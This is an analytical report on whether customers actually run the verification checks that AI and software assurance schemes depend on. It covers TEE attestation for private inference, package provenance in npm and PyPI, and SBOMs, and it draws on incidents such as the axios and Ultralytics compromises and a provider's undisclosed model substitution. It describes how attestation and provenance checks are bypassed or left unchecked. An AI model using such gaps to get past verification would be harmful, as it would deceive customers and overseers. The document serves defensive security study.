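# Do customers actually run the checks that AI assurance schemes depend on?

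## What a customer-run check is and which AI schemes rely on one

A customer-run check is a test that the customer for a piece of software, an AI model or an AI service runs to confirm the provider's claim about it. The claim may be about where a file came from, which model is answering, or who can read the customer's data. An assurance scheme is an arrangement meant to give others grounds to believe such a claim, and many current schemes for AI include a customer-run check.

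Cohere, a Canadian AI company, relies on a customer-run check in Model Vault, its service for running language models for businesses. In September 2026 the company said that a new version would keep customers' data hidden even from Cohere (Kerner, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, 2026). The model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer isolated by the hardware so that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter its contents. At startup the hardware records which software has loaded and signs a report. Cohere publishes the values expected in the report so that customers can compare them, and describes the code as open to inspection. Its documentation, *Remote Attestation*, presents this as a move from "trust us" to "verify it yourself".

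If no customer verifies the report, the service may well still be running exactly the code that Cohere published. But a customer whose provider was dishonest or had suffered a break-in would notice nothing different, so an unverified report gives customers no more reason for confidence than the provider's word did. Gaynor, in *Signatures are like backups*, compares an unverified signature to a backup that nobody has tried to restore, and says that such a signature provides zero guarantee.

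In Cohere's design, customers run a proxy, a small program on their own side of the connection. It fetches the report, compares it with the published values and refuses to connect if they differ. The product also shows a verification badge in its app and attaches to every response a certificate that the customer's own software can examine. But users can ignore the badge, and an application works just as well if it ignores the certificate.

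A provider can also sell the protection without switching it on. A breach at Phala, which offers only TEE-based AI services, came to light in November 2026, and the affected server was running in a developer bypass mode. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, adds that an outside developer had already reported similar problems with Phala's live traffic. In the month up to 11 November, a single intermediary, OpenRouter, sent Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens (fragments of text) a day.

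### Hashes, signatures and roles

A hash is a short string that a fixed formula computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and for modern formulas nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. If the hash of the software on a distant machine equals the hash of the published code, the two are the same software, but only in the parts that were hashed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of high severity, in a TEE-based service that handles private messages. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, draws from that audit the lesson that the measurement, which is the hash the hardware takes, also needs to include settings such as feature flags and environment variables. Otherwise an operator can change how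 the software behaves without changing the hash.

A digital signature is a value made with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. A signature doesn't show that the file is any good, and it is useless to a customer who has the wrong public key. Gaynor considers the choice of key the hardest problem in package signing.

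Every kind of check has three roles. The provider supplies the thing being checked and the evidence about it. The verifier, which can be a program or a party, tests the evidence against expected values and returns pass or fail. The relying party, usually the customer, acts on that result. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe the standard version of this scheme for hardware reports, which adds a role for whoever supplies the expected values, known as reference values. They also point out that after the verifier judges the evidence, the relying party judges the verifier's result by its own rules. One company can hold several of these roles, and it matters a good deal which ones.

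A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A hospital's case for using an outside AI service might claim that the provider cannot read patient records and cite the provider's hardware report as evidence. The argument then depends on the hospital's software examining that report, even if the document never mentions this step.

### The steps of a check

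Written out in full, a check has five steps:

1. Evidence exists.
2. Somebody runs the verifier on it.
3. The verifier compares the result with the right expected value.
4. The customer stops on failure, and does not install the file or send the data.
5. The customer tells others.

Any of these steps can fail while the others appear to work. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry whose scripts re-test AI providers' hardware reports every day, has examples of failures in the early steps. One listed model has "e2ee", for end-to-end encryption, in its name, but a request for its report returned the answer that none was available. Phala's verification tool read certificates from Nvidia and Intel with signature checking turned off, so a customer who ran it and saw a pass had confirmed very little. The registry inherited the same flaw and lists it among its own limitations. At another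 provider, NEAR AI, the gateway that vets the machines behind it had no list of allowed hashes, so it would have accepted any Intel-protected machine with up-to-date firmware.

Gloria Z argues that a service should accept no user data until the client has verified the report, because otherwise the data sits for a time on a machine that no outsider has confirmed. A customer who sends the prompt before examining the report may learn that something was wrong, but too late to withhold the prompt.

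Unlike the rest, telling others benefits everybody except the customer who has already stopped. In November 2026 security researchers published the results of a test in which they planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many providers, then dropped three of them and removed 125 endpoints (the addresses at which a provider serves a model) from its list of services that promise to keep no data. Some of those removals were precautionary. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company also notified every customer who might have been affected. Most of those customers had tested nothing themselves. How far a few such checkers can protect a whole market depends on conditions that need separate discussion.

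### The check rate

A completed check is one in which the steps from evidence to stopping all take place. The check rate is the share of occasions on which that happens, and it is a product:

check rate = P(evidence exists) × P(verifier run, given evidence) × P(right comparison, given a run) × P(stop on failure, given a right comparison)

In an invented example, evidence exists on 90% of occasions, customers run the verifier on half of those, they have the right expected value 80% of the time when they do, and 70% of those who have it would stop if the check failed. The check rate is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 25%, though no single factor is below one half. The check rate also cannot exceed the smallest factor. If customers run the verifier on 2% of the occasions when they could, then doubling the supply of evidence from 50% to 100% of occasions raises the maximum check rate from 1%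 to 2%.

The rate for each step has to be measured among customers who completed the earlier steps, and published figures often are not. If one survey finds that half of customers run the verifier and another finds that half hold the right expected value, the share who do both could be anywhere from zero to 50%. Multiplying the two rates gives 25%, which is probably too low because customers who are careful at one step are likely to be careful at others.

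The last factor in the formula, how often a customer would stop when a check fails, is hard to measure. Most checks pass, so there are few chances to observe this, and finding out usually takes an experiment or an actual incident.

"Occasion" also needs a definition. A company that verifies a service only on the day it signs the contract has checked one connection out of perhaps millions. Cohere's proxy verifies every session. Depending on the hardware, it either issues a fresh challenge each time it fetches the encryption key or accepts certificates that expire after a few minutes.

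### Optional, enforced and delegated checks

An optional check, such as verifying Cohere's per-response certificate, happens only if the customer chooses to run it. With an enforced check, such as the one in Cohere's proxy, software runs the check automatically and blocks use if it fails. Apple built its cloud AI service around an enforced check. *Private Cloud Compute* describes a design in which the user's device encrypts a request only to servers whose measurements match a release in a public log. Tinfoil's *Understanding Verifiability* describes a client library that automatically verifies the report and compares the running code's measurement with the one the company has published.

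Enforcement most improves the running and stopping factors, which it can raise to nearly 100% among people who use that client. It cannot supply a good expected value. A client with an empty or mistaken list of allowed hashes will accept the wrong software on every connection, and its users will have less reason to look than if they ran the check by hand.

A delegated check is one that another party runs on the customer's behalf. In the first stage of a feature in its browser's AI assistant, Brave verified the hardware report itself and showed the user a green label. Brave's *Verifiable Privacy and Transparency* also sets out a plan to move the verification into the browser, so that users could reconfirm it on their own machines. Until that happens, users have to trust Brave instead of the AI provider. That may be an improvement, because Brave does not run the servers being checked. Delegating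 the check to the provider is much worse, because the design is meant to work without anyone having to trust the cloud company. Yet Eisoldt and colleagues found that most cloud offerings of this type still require customers to rely on the cloud company itself to perform attestation, the step that produces and tests the hardware report.

Real schemes combine these types of check. Apple's device accepts only software that matches the public log, but it cannot determine whether that software respects privacy. Apple leaves that to outside researchers. It promises to publish each build within 90 days of logging it, so a device could accept software before any outsider has had a chance to read it.

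Inspection by volunteers doesn't catch everything either. In early November 2026, an attacker ran malicious code on NEAR AI's service through a flaw in software inside the TEE. Miller writes that the hardware protection worked. A completed check of the hash would have passed throughout. A company called teemoon had reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July and had flagged in August that the relevant control routes needed no password, but it missed the two further weaknesses that the attacker used.

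### AI schemes with a check on the customer's side

Four kinds of scheme put a check in the customer's hands.

| Scheme | What it claims | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed model files | This model file came from the named publisher and nobody has altered it | Whoever downloads the file, or their download tool, must verify the signature with the publisher's real key |
| Attested private inference | The service runs known code in isolated hardware, and the operator cannot read the prompts | The customer's client software must verify the hardware report before it sends anything |
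| Tests of model identity | The model that answers is the one the customer chose and paid for | The customer must query the service and compare its answers with those of a known copy |
| Local evaluation by deployers | The model performs safely enough in this particular use | The organization deploying the model must test it on its own tasks and hold back if it fails |

Evidence is scarcest for model identity. A provider or a middleman can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model, and the answers may still look fine. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) states that users today cannot check which model produced a response, and that judging from the output is unreliable. The company is working on a cryptographic proof that would accompany each response and tie it to a model the provider had committed to in advance. Gloria Z, writing a few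 months earlier, estimated that such proofs cause a slowdown of several orders of magnitude. Services that offer hardware reports are a partial exception. On 5 May 2026, a strict client for NEAR AI compared the model named in the report with the one it had requested, and found that a Qwen model had been substituted for DeepSeek-V3.1. Someone had to write that comparison into the client, and a cryptographic proof would also need a verifier at the customer's end.

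Some people want to use these checks for much more than commercial privacy. Gloria Z proposes that governments could verify AI agreements by building on products companies already sell, since an auditor's test of a TEE is much the same as the one a user's client runs at the start of a session. She acknowledges that a report covers only one deployment, and the same machine could be running a second one that nobody has asked about.

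### Producing evidence, being able to check it, and checking it

In surveys of security practice, it is easy to confuse three quantities that belong to different parts of the formula: how often providers produce evidence, how often customers who wanted to check it could do so, and how often customers actually check. To be able to check, a customer needs a working tool, the right key or reference value, and instructions that an ordinary engineer can follow. An organization that answers yes to "do you use signed software?" may mean any of the three.

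Outsiders can often see when a scheme produces evidence that customers are unable to check. Gaynor lists signs that a signing system has neglected verification: documentation that explains signing at length but barely mentions verification, signing tools that ship before any usable verification tools, and designers who cannot say what a customer gains from a valid signature. In one daily snapshot of the hardware-report registry, 22 models appeared under providers that advertise protected inference, and one passed on every layer that the registry's automatic tests require. Several of the others failed for ordinary reasons such as timeouts or retired model names, but a customer trying to verify them that day would still have been unable to do so.

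It is harder to tell whether customers who can run a check actually do, because a customer who skips one normally leaves no trace. Sometimes verification requires a separate download of a signature file or key, and whoever hosts the file can count the requests. That count doesn't show whether the customer ran the verifier, or ran it with the right key.

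## Package signatures and build records

Software packages are the best place to find out how often customers actually run checks, because developers have signed packages for decades and a few of the organizations that distribute them have published counts. A package is a bundle of code that other programs reuse. Packages are stored in registries, such as PyPI for the programming language Python and npm for JavaScript. An installer, such as pip for Python, fetches a package along with everything it depends on, so a single command can bring in code from hundreds of people the customer has never heard of.

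### Long-lived keys

The older way to sign a package uses PGP, a signing and encryption system from 1991. The author generates a pair of keys, keeps the secret one for years and puts the public one on a key server, a kind of directory. For each release, the author signs the file and uploads the signature next to it. The customer has to download both files, find the public key, decide whether it really belongs to the author, and run a separate program to verify the signature. pip never did any of this, so anyone who typed the ordinary install command got the package whether its signature was good, bad or missing.

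PyPI stopped supporting PGP signatures in May 2023. In *Removing PGP from PyPI*, Stufft reported an audit of the signatures it held. Over three years, package authors had uploaded about 50,000 signatures made with 1,069 different keys. About 30% of the keys did not appear on the major public key servers, so a customer would have had nowhere obvious to find them. Nearly half of the others had expired or lacked valid information tying them to an owner. A customer could therefore have meaningfully verified 36% of the keys. Even if those keys had made all 50,000 signatures, those signatures would have covered only 0.3% of the files.

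The 36% is the share of keys that somebody could have checked, on one day in May 2023, and the audit contains no information about whether anybody did. It still gives a useful ceiling, since at most 0.3% of the files could have had a completed check by this route. (The ceiling for installs could be a little different, because a few signed packages might have been very popular.)

PyPI had kept supporting PGP signatures in the hope that some system was using them. Since it dropped support, uploads that include a signature still succeed, but PyPI silently ignores the signature, so an author could go on signing releases for years without noticing the change.

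A registry can increase the number of signed packages by requiring signatures. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires a PGP signature on every file, and *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found signing keys on 99% of the Maven packages sampled. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared the number and quality of signatures on Maven, PyPI, Docker Hub and Hugging Face, the main public site for AI models, and concluded that registry operators have an important influence on signing. But requiring signatures on uploads doesn't oblige downloaders to check them, and neither study measured how often signatures were verified.

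Signatures can also be common but prove little. Developers can sign commits, which are recorded changes to a program's source code. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) covers 5.87 billion commits in World of Code, a research archive of public code, and 17.59% of them are signed, far more than PyPI's 0.3%. *Scaling Author Identity Disambiguation to the World of Code* (2026) traces the keys behind the signatures. GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, uses one key of its own to sign every commit that a user makes through its website. That key and one other platform key account for 95.9% of all the pairings of an author with a key. A customer who verified one of these signatures would learn that somebody logged in to the author's account had made the change, but the signature would be just as valid if that person had stolen the account.

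### Short-lived identities

Newer systems get rid of the key that an author has to guard for years. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* describes how PyPI's version works, which the security firm helped to build. The sequence is roughly this:

1. The maintainer tells PyPI, once, which code repository and which workflow may publish the package. A workflow is a script that a service such as GitHub Actions runs to build and release software. PyPI calls this arrangement trusted publishing.
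2. At release time, GitHub gives the running workflow a short-lived credential that names the repository and the workflow. PyPI accepts the credential and returns an upload token that soon expires.
3. The workflow creates a throwaway key pair and presents the same credential to Sigstore, a free public signing service. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the throwaway key to that repository and workflow.
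4. The workflow signs a provenance attestation, which is a statement of where and how the package was built and published. The attestation includes the file's name and hash.
5. PyPI verifies the attestation and publishes it alongside the package.
6. The customer runs pip, which installs the package without looking at the attestation.

PEP 740, the Python standard for these attestations, specifies how PyPI should receive, verify and redistribute them, but it defines no procedure for installers. Trail of Bits called this an unacceptable end state because attestations protect people "only insofar as they're actually verified". It also described work on a plugin that would let pip verify them.

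PyPI checks each Python package attestation once, at upload, and customers trust PyPI to have done it properly. This gives some protection, because a stranger cannot attach a valid attestation in the project's name. But a stranger who has stolen a maintainer's token can upload a package without an attestation, and most packages don't have one. To catch this, the customer would need to notice that the previous release had an attestation and the new one doesn't.

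The new design has succeeded on the supply side. The official GitHub publishing workflow has generated attestations by default since October 2024. PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of uploads over the previous year included an attestation, more than fifty times the PGP ceiling.

Other counts vary widely depending on which packages they include. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) gives 2.0% to 6.6% across four registries, based on the latest version of each package, including packages that nobody has updated for years. Santos-Grueiro looked only at packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and found signed provenance on 51.4% of the popular npm packages and 25.9% of the randomly chosen ones. A customer who mostly installs well-known, actively maintained JavaScript packages will often have signed provenance to check.

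Package authors still have trouble with signing, too. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026) collects the issues that users of five identity-based signing systems reported on GitHub, and concludes that these systems shift usability problems rather than solving them.

### What the installers do by default

By default, none of the usual installers for Python and JavaScript rejects a package because its provenance is missing or has changed. This was still true of pnpm at the end of 2026, and the latest available documentation for the others suggests the same.

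The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*, updated in 2026, states that neither pip nor its faster rival uv verifies attestations when installing packages. According to the programmer and blogger Willison, pip 26.1 added experimental support for lock files, which record the exact version of each package a project uses, and a way to hold back very new releases. Neither feature verifies attestations. Python's new lock file format, pylock.toml, can also record which repository and workflow published each package.

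Brett Cannon, who wrote the lock-file standard, suggests in snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* that a short piece of code could compare this record with what the registry currently reports. Without such a check, a person reviewing an update to the lock file might notice that the publisher's details had vanished, but this is hard to spot because lock files are long, machine-written lists.

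A Python user who wants to verify an attestation directly can run a separate command. ONNX, a project that provides a common file format for AI models, gives its users the command for its own package, including the repository address they should expect. A user who finds these instructions doesn't have to search for the right reference value. The Handbook warns that the command is experimental and may change.

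npm has a built-in command, `npm audit signatures`, that verifies provenance, but the customer has to run it separately, after the package is already on the machine. In July 2026, GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced a new major version of npm with stricter defaults for installing. npm now blocks packages from running their own scripts during installation, and it refuses packages fetched from outside the registry, unless the customer allows them. These are enforced checks, and probably valuable ones. Refusing a package with missing provenance is not among the listed changes.

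pnpm, another installer for npm packages, comes closest among the well-known tools. Since November 2025 it has had a setting called `trustPolicy`. With the value `no-downgrade`, pnpm refuses any version of a package that has weaker publishing evidence than an earlier version had. pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings* lists the default as off. Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, recommends pnpm to developers who use its packages for this reason, because pnpm can block an untrusted package during installation and npm verifies only afterwards.

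pnpm's check is weaker than a verified signature. Kochan, in *pnpm 11.3*, lists the fields that it reads: the time of publication, whether the registry recorded a trusted publisher, and whether it recorded provenance. pnpm compares what the registry reports about one release with what it reports about others. A dishonest or hacked registry could therefore fool it.

By contrast, aube, a lesser-known installer, applies the no-downgrade rule unless the customer turns it off. But aube's *Trust policy downgrades* lists, under the heading "Wall of shame", 12 popular packages that the installer exempts by default because their authors publish some releases with evidence and others without.

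| Installer | Does an ordinary install refuse a package whose provenance has disappeared? | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| pip, uv | No | Run a separate command on the downloaded file, or read changes to the lock file |
| npm | No | Run `npm audit signatures` after installing |
| pnpm | No | Turn on `trustPolicy: no-downgrade` |
| aube | Yes, apart from 12 exempted packages | Add exceptions or turn the rule off |

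### How many customers turned a check on

Docker has published the most direct measurement. Its registry, Docker Hub, distributes container images, each of which bundles a program with the system files it needs. In 2015 Docker introduced Content Trust, which let publishers sign images. Customers could choose to enforce the check by setting the variable `DOCKER_CONTENT_TRUST` to 1, which made their client verify signatures on every download.

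Fewer than 0.05% of image downloads used the feature when Docker (2025) began to retire it. Docker gave the same figure in 2026, when it scheduled the final shutdown for 8 December.

The figure counts downloads, and automated systems download the same images repeatedly, so the share of customers who verify images could be higher or lower. It excludes anyone who verifies images with newer tools such as Cosign and Notation. It also comes from the end of the product's life, after what Docker describes as a significant decline. Some publishers never signed their images, so some downloads had no signature to check. Docker did sign its own Official Images, though, so customers could have verified those. Even if the true rate among people who could have checked were twenty times higher, it would be 1%.

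The few Docker customers who checked signatures, by turning on Content Trust, were worse off than those who didn't. Docker's client saved the signing certificates and never refreshed them, and in August 2025 the oldest ones began to expire. Downloads of Official Images then started to fail for these customers only, and Docker advised them to turn Content Trust off.

In September 2026 Santos-Grueiro searched GitHub and found 4,516 public repositories, belonging to 2,645 owners, that had turned on pnpm's no-downgrade rule. The search misses private projects, and we can't calculate an adoption rate without knowing how many projects use pnpm. The count does at least show that thousands of people will opt in to a check of this kind within ten months.

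pnpm can skip the provenance rule for packages older than a set age, and it can also hold back packages newer than a set age. Of the 588 repositories that set both limits, 157 had unintentionally chosen values that left the rule nothing to check except packages they had exempted from the waiting period. Their owners would presumably still have answered yes if a survey had asked whether they checked provenance.

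There seems to be no comparable public count of how often developers run `npm audit signatures` or how often anyone verifies a package's Sigstore signature before installing it.

### The axios release of 31 March 2026

On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests, and published two malicious versions. About 174,000 other npm packages depend on axios. The attack comes close to a natural experiment on provenance, because two consecutive releases had almost the same code but only the first had a trusted-publisher record.

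According to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026), the npm registry listed GitHub Actions as the publisher of version 1.14.0, the genuine release, and included a trusted-publisher entry. For 1.14.1, it listed the maintainer's personal account and had no such entry. The email address on the account had also changed. Anyone could read these records in the package's public metadata.

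The attacker published 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC, and npm removed it at about 03:40. In between, the registry listed it as the latest version, so anyone who ran `npm install axios` without specifying a version received it. Santos-Grueiro ran pnpm's rule on the reconstructed releases and found that it would have blocked both malicious versions. The rule was about four months old at the time of the attack and was off by default. An ordinary npm install didn't make the comparison.

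We don't know how many installations pnpm blocked that night, so the case shows what the defaults did but not how many customers had changed them.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that an automated workflow downloaded and ran Axios 1.14.1 as part of signing the company's Mac applications, including ChatGPT Desktop and Codex. The workflow had access to the certificate that lets customers' computers confirm that an application comes from OpenAI. The company concluded that the attacker had probably not obtained the certificate, mainly because of the order and timing of the workflow's steps. It replaced the certificate anyway and required Mac users to update by 8 May.

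An attacker with the certificate could have signed fake software so that it appeared to come from OpenAI. macOS verifies such signatures by default, so almost every Mac user would have run the check, but the fake application could have passed until OpenAI and Apple blocked it. A check that nobody ran earlier in the supply chain could therefore have made Apple's check much less useful.

OpenAI named a misconfigured workflow as the root cause and described two problems with it. The workflow referred to an outside component by a floating tag, a label that the component's owner can move to new code at any time, instead of a commit hash, which identifies one exact version. It also set no `minimumReleaseAge`, the setting that makes an installer wait before accepting a new release. OpenAI did not list the missing provenance check as a cause, although it later began installing software to validate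 the provenance of new packages.

The emphasis on waiting looks right. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and involved 41 malicious releases. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, while pnpm's provenance rule would have flagged 17. Those 17 include the five that the wait would have let through, so a customer using both would have avoided all 41. However, Santos-Grueiro had to infer that those five lacked provenance, because the registry had deleted the records. Waiting also depends on somebody else finding the problem in the meantime.

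In May 2026 another attack, on a set of packages called TanStack, reached two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI had already decided to run checks, but its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) explains that the company was still rolling out its new controls and that these two machines didn't yet have the settings that would have blocked the download. The attacker got into repositories that contained signing certificates for several of OpenAI's products, and Mac users had to update again. A company's policy can require a check on every machine while many machines still don't run it.

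### False alarms

If installers had enforced provenance, they would also have blocked a fair number of legitimate packages. Santos-Grueiro tried to install the latest versions of the 1,000 most popular npm packages with pnpm's rule turned on, and 16 (1.6%) failed. Of 997 recently updated packages, 76 (7.6%) failed. These rates are per package, and a project may install many at once.

One release, version 6.3.1 of semver, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. Semver is a small library that many tools depend on. In June 2023 its maintainers fixed a security flaw and published the fix with provenance. In July one of them added the same fix to an older series of the package and published it by hand as 6.3.1, without provenance. pnpm therefore refuses this security fix as a possible takeover. Of the 4,516 repositories that had turned the rule on, 994 had written an exception for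 6.3.1.

A narrower rule that compared a release only with others in the same series would let 6.3.1 through, but also axios 0.30.4, the second malicious version. The maintainers had published the previous release in that older series, 0.30.3, by hand from the same account, so both releases lacked provenance. Santos-Grueiro concludes that no version of the rule can distinguish a recent manual fix from an attack.

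Exceptions also carry risks. A customer who responded to the false alarm on the genuine axios 0.30.3 by exempting the whole package would then have accepted 0.30.4. Santos-Grueiro found 290 repositories that exempt whole packages rather than single versions.

Some stricter checks would be close to unusable. Raising an alert whenever the full identity in the signing certificate changes would have flagged 75.8% of the packages with at least two releases signed in the new way. This is largely because many certificates include the branch or release name, which changes routinely. Leaving that name out of the comparison reduces the figure to 13.9%.

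Maintainers can prevent most of these false alarms. In April 2026 the maintainers of uuid, another widely used library, released a security fix for three older series and published one of them by hand, which pnpm blocked. Five days later they published it again through the trusted workflow, and pnpm accepted it. For now, publishing by hand creates extra work only for customers who run the check. If more projects used the same workflow for every release, installers could turn the check on by default with far less disruption.

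### Attacks through the legitimate workflow

Another objection is that provenance shows where a package came from, not whether it is safe. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) makes this case using the axios attack, whose perpetrators had also targeted its author. It argues that because the attackers controlled the maintainer's computer and logged-in sessions, a provenance record would simply have confirmed that the right person had published the release.

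The essay wrongly describes the provenance of the malicious axios version as valid. The metadata that Datadog published shows that the trusted-publisher record was missing; the attacker had bypassed the publishing workflow.

The argument still holds despite the mistake. pnpm checks only whether evidence is present. Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers could have used access they already had to add evidence and get 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule. For axios, the attacker could have used the stolen account to register a new trusted publisher. Attackers have had little reason to do this while so few customers check, so the rule would probably work less well if everyone used it than its results on past attacks suggest.

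In the 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which publishes a popular AI library for recognizing objects in images, provenance checks would have missed two malicious releases and flagged two others. The attacker published the first two, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, through the project's own workflow, so a customer who compared their provenance with that of earlier releases would have seen nothing wrong. The attacker uploaded the other two, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, using an old token that the project had failed to cancel. These had no attestation, so a rule like pnpm's would have flagged both.

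To see how common each type is, Santos-Grueiro also reviewed every npm malware advisory from April 2023 to September 2026 that involved an established package. Of 4,229 malicious versions, 119 (about 3%) came through the project's own trusted publisher. The security company Socket notes that some releases in recent waves of attacks had valid provenance, so this share may grow.

So far, the larger gap has been missing evidence. Only 17.5% of the attacked packages had ever published a release with provenance or a trusted publisher, so the rest had no earlier record to compare a later release with. The 17.5% estimate is uncertain, because two large campaigns supply about half of the packages with earlier evidence, and the 95% interval runs from 6.5% to 43.9%. The pnpm rule would have flagged at most 12% of the malicious versions.

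In March 2026 an attacker uploaded malicious versions of litellm directly to PyPI. Litellm is a library that gives programs a common way to call different AI models. The project had not been using attestations, so the lack of one on the malicious versions could not have warned customers. It adopted them after the attack.

### Records that nobody checked at installation

Attestations can be useful even when no customer looks at them. Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that responders to the Ultralytics attack could audit what had happened, during and after the incident, because the project used trusted publishing and attestations. An attestation links a published file to a repository and a workflow. Without it, an investigator has to rely on what the maintainers and the registry report to work out which releases came from the workflow and which from a stolen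 token.

Gaynor's comparison of an unverified signature to an untested backup is therefore a bit too harsh. An attestation that every customer ignored can help everyone a day later if one competent person reads it, because it shortens the investigation and helps customers find out whether they installed a bad version. But signing schemes usually advertise a different benefit. The attestation does nothing to protect a customer who has already run the code, and the Ultralytics investigation doesn't support citing attestations as evidence that customers will not install a tampered package.

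### Model files

There is much less evidence about the weights of AI models, the large files of numbers that make up a model. Schorlemmer and colleagues included Hugging Face in their comparison, but they studied how publishers sign models. Docker's figure has no obvious equivalent for model downloads. There is also no good public evidence that the common tools for downloading weights reject a model whose publisher's signature is missing or wrong.

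Signatures on AI software do not fill this gap. ONNX's attestation covers the Python package that reads and writes model files. A customer who verifies the package learns nothing about the model files they later open with it, which could come from anywhere. The same is true of Ultralytics.

A company that depends on signed weights can test in an afternoon whether its own tools check them. It can change one byte in a copy of a signed model and see whether the model still loads, then restore the file, delete the signature and try again. The second test matters more because many tools already catch damaged files by comparing hashes. Comparing hashes would not have caught the malicious axios release, which was an intact file with a valid hash and lacked only the publisher's record.

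## Component lists that customers receive

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. To use one, the customer has to compare the list with public information about each component, whereas verifying a package signature gives a pass or a fail. The customer also has to repeat the comparison for as long as the software is in use, because researchers keep finding flaws in old components.

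### What the list contains and how to use it

In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from 13 other countries updated their guidance on what an SBOM should contain. According to CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the list should give each component's name, version, producer, license and hash, and at least one identifier that can be used to look it up in a database. It should also record which components include which others, and who made the list, when and with what tool.

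Here is part of an SBOM for an invented product, Ward Notes 3.1, which a hospital might buy to manage patient notes:

| Component | Version | Identifier | Included by |
|---|---|---|---|
| example-web | 5.0.2 | pkg:npm/example-web@5.0.2 | Ward Notes |
| example-log | 1.8.0 | pkg:npm/example-log@1.8.0 | Ward Notes |
| example-zip | 0.9.4 | pkg:npm/example-zip@0.9.4 | example-log |

Real software component lists (SBOMs) are long. The 620 analyzed in the SESAM project's *Beyond just a list of dependencies* contain 181,283 entries, or about 290 each.

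Suppose that somebody announces a serious flaw in all versions of example-zip before 1.0. To benefit from the SBOM, the hospital has to do five things:

1. Receive the list for the version it runs, and a new one with every update.
2. Parse it, which means loading it into a scanner that can read its format.
3. Match each component's identifier against databases of known vulnerabilities.
4. Discard false matches, for example if Ward Notes never uses the faulty part of example-zip.
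5. Act, by installing a fixed version, pressing the supplier for one, or restricting the program until it arrives.

The hospital's staff have probably never heard of example-zip, which is in Ward Notes only because example-log contains it. Much of an SBOM's value comes from revealing components like this. CISA also wants recipients to be able to rule out a new vulnerability when the affected component isn't on the list, but they can safely do so only if the list is complete. If the supplier had listed example-log but not the components inside it, the hospital would have found no match and might have stopped looking.

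### ENISA's survey

At the end of 2025 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, asked organizations how they produce and use SBOMs. It received 334 responses. ENISA's *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), published in June, gives these results on the customer's side:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How often do you receive an SBOM for software you buy? | Never 39%, rarely 39%, always 2% |
| How large is the gap between generating SBOMs and using them? | Significant 23%, moderate 44%, closed 7% |
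| Do your supplier contracts require SBOMs? | Mandatory 10%, ad hoc 37%, planned 27% |
| How many of your suppliers meet your SBOM requirements? | At most a quarter of them 45%, at least three quarters 2% |

Many of the same organizations produce SBOMs themselves. 74% have partly or fully automated SBOM generation for each release, and 78% say they have begun adopting SBOMs in some form.

For purchased software, then, the check usually fails at its first step because the customer has no list to read. A determined customer can generate one by running a tool that analyzes the finished program, but that list will probably miss some components. The 39% figure is a share of organizations, not products, so we can't infer from it what fraction of purchased software comes with an SBOM.

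ENISA reports that most respondents did not know whether or how their organization consumes SBOMs. It may be that nobody there reads them, or that the respondent works in a different department from the person who does. The second explanation is plausible because 65% of the responses came from organizations with more than 250 employees.

The figures on the gap are harder to interpret because "moderate" is each respondent's own judgment, so two companies with identical habits could easily choose different answers. ENISA infers from the gap that organizations use SBOMs mainly for compliance, but its other results don't really support this. When it asked about the primary use, 29% chose finding and patching vulnerabilities, 22% chose checking open-source licenses, and 19% chose meeting regulatory requirements.

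Respondents chose to take part, and they are not typical software buyers. About 88% are private companies, more than 80% expect an EU law on SBOMs to affect them directly, and 54% work in IT or manufacturing. A hospital or town council that had never heard of SBOMs would have had little reason to answer. The share of ordinary customers who receive and use SBOMs is therefore probably lower than ENISA's figures.

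The overrepresentation of large companies could instead lead the survey to understate mature adoption. About a quarter of the micro and small enterprises described their adoption as mature and fully automated, compared with 6% of large ones. But that quarter is roughly a dozen companies, some of which sell SBOM tools, so the difference is weak evidence.

### Studies of users and of published files

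Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024), in *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders*, found much more encouraging results. Of 31 people who consume SBOMs, 11 said they use them daily and 9 weekly. However, the researchers found most of their candidates by searching GitHub for people who had worked on SBOM-related files and by posting on SBOM mailing lists. They invited more than 4,400 people and kept 150 valid responses. The result shows that people who already use SBOMs tend to use them often, but not how many customers use them.

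The same study included 22 contributors to critical open-source projects, whom the researchers did not choose for their interest in SBOMs. Nine were unfamiliar with SBOMs, and seven knew about them but had not adopted them. One interviewee imagined a large organization whose vendors all started supplying accurate SBOMs overnight, and asked, "what are you going to do with this?"

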